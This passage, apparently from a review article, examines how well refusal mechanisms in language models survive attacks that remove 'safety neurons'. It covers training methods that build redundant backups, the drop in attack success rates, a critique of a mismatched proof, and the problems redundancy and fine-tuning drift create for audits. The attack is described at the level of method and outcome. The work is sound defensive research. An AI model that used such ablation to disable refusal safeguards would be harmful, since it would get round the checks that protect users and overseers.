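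Xie and colleagues checked that the low counts after neuron removal did not come from a broken model. Without its refusal neurons, the trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.3 per cent on science questions, down from 62.6, and 81.8 per cent on school mathematics, up from 80.7. The training took about 15 minutes for the model they timed, and general test scores did not fall. However, most of the gain may not come from distributing refusal over more neurons. Simpler versions of the training, including ordinary fine-tuning with nothing switched off, left Qwen2.5-7B answering 21 to 38 of the 313 requests after neuron removal, down from 279.

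A third method, *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), builds in backups while a developer fine-tunes a model for another task. It re-estimates every 200 steps which neurons carry safety information, and trains the model to refuse with those neurons switched off. In Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of an attack that removes safety neurons fell from 89 to 4 per cent. Accuracy on the developer's own task fell by 1 to 7 points, with the largest loss in school mathematics.

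Gao and colleagues also offer a proof that their method lowers an upper bound on the attack's success, but its assumptions don't match their aim. The proof supposes that an attacker succeeds by disabling any one of *s* safety neurons, each with probability *α*, which gives

chance of success = 1 − (1 − *α*)^*s*

With *α* at 0.1, this chance rises from 65 per cent for 10 neurons to 88 per cent for 20, so adding safety neurons makes the model weaker. This happens under AND wiring, where refusal needs every neuron. If the neurons were backups for one another, the attacker would have to disable them all, and the chance would be *α*^*s*, which shrinks as *s* grows. The proof derives its improvement by assuming that the attacker cannot reach the neurons switched off during training, but all of them are active in the finished model. The case for NeuronGuard therefore rests on the experiments.

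### Whether backups make an audit harder

Deliberate redundancy makes single ablations less informative, because designers add it so that removing one part changes nothing. It may also push a mechanism into forms that the auditor's tools cannot detect. In the Llama3-8B model that Coalson and Hong trained, the first five directions were two to three times as active on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, but the last five were barely active on either. Coalson and Hong suggest that later training rounds taught the model to refuse in nonlinear ways, which a search for directions would miss. They did not test this, but something other than the ten directions must support refusal, since the model still refuses without them.

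Refusal also became harder to separate from general ability. When Coalson and Hong removed safety neurons from four original models, three complied with at least 85 per cent of harmful requests after losing less than 8 per cent of their general accuracy. The trained models lost about 19 per cent before any of them complied that often. Coalson and Hong read this as a sign of redundancy among neurons, but it could also mean that refusal now shares more neurons with other abilities. In either case, an auditor can no longer remove refusal from the trained models while leaving their other abilities nearly intact, so it is harder to tell whether ablation has disabled a safety mechanism or damaged the model as a whole.

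But an auditor may not need to find the whole mechanism. If a developer lists the parts that training switched off, the auditor can remove those parts and check that the model still refuses and still works. Passing this check supports the limited but useful claim that refusal survives this damage on these prompts. Redundancy makes refusal harder to explain but can make its robustness easier to test. For a harmful behaviour that a developer says it has removed, redundancy only makes the audit harder, because the auditor would have to rule out every remaining backup.

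### Mechanisms that move during later training

An audit describes one version of a model, and developers often train models further. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked how the circuits for various tasks changed as they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They measured the effect of every connection on the output before and after training, and added up the changes:

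circuit distance = Σ |effect before − effect after|

Circuits changed substantially, even for tasks the models had already mastered. Connections in attention blocks changed more than those in feed-forward blocks, though some of that difference may be noise. When Chen and colleagues mapped the same circuit twice at the same moment, using different data samples, the two maps agreed less well for attention blocks (in one experiment, the rank correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.96 for feed-forward blocks).

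A practical test by Chen and colleagues supports the conclusion that circuit maps go out of date as a model is trained. They located 800 components important for arithmetic and trained only those. The model did about as well when they trained 800 random components instead. It did better when they chose the components from a circuit mapped after a trial run of the same training. This shows that mechanisms can move, but none of the tasks they tracked involved refusing harmful requests, so it doesn't show how far a safety mechanism would move.

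When Gao and colleagues replaced NeuronGuard's regularly updated list of safety neurons with one drawn up at the start, the success rate of the neuron-removal attack rose from 4 to 29 per cent. They conclude that the fixed list went out of date. But they also used a different method to choose the neurons on that list, which may explain part of the gap. NeuronGuard also deliberately pushes safety information into new neurons, so ordinary fine-tuning may move that information less.

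After a model is updated, an auditor should repeat the search for neurons involved in refusal as well as the ablation. If removing the neurons found before the update no longer affects refusal, the mechanism may have gained backups or moved elsewhere in the network.
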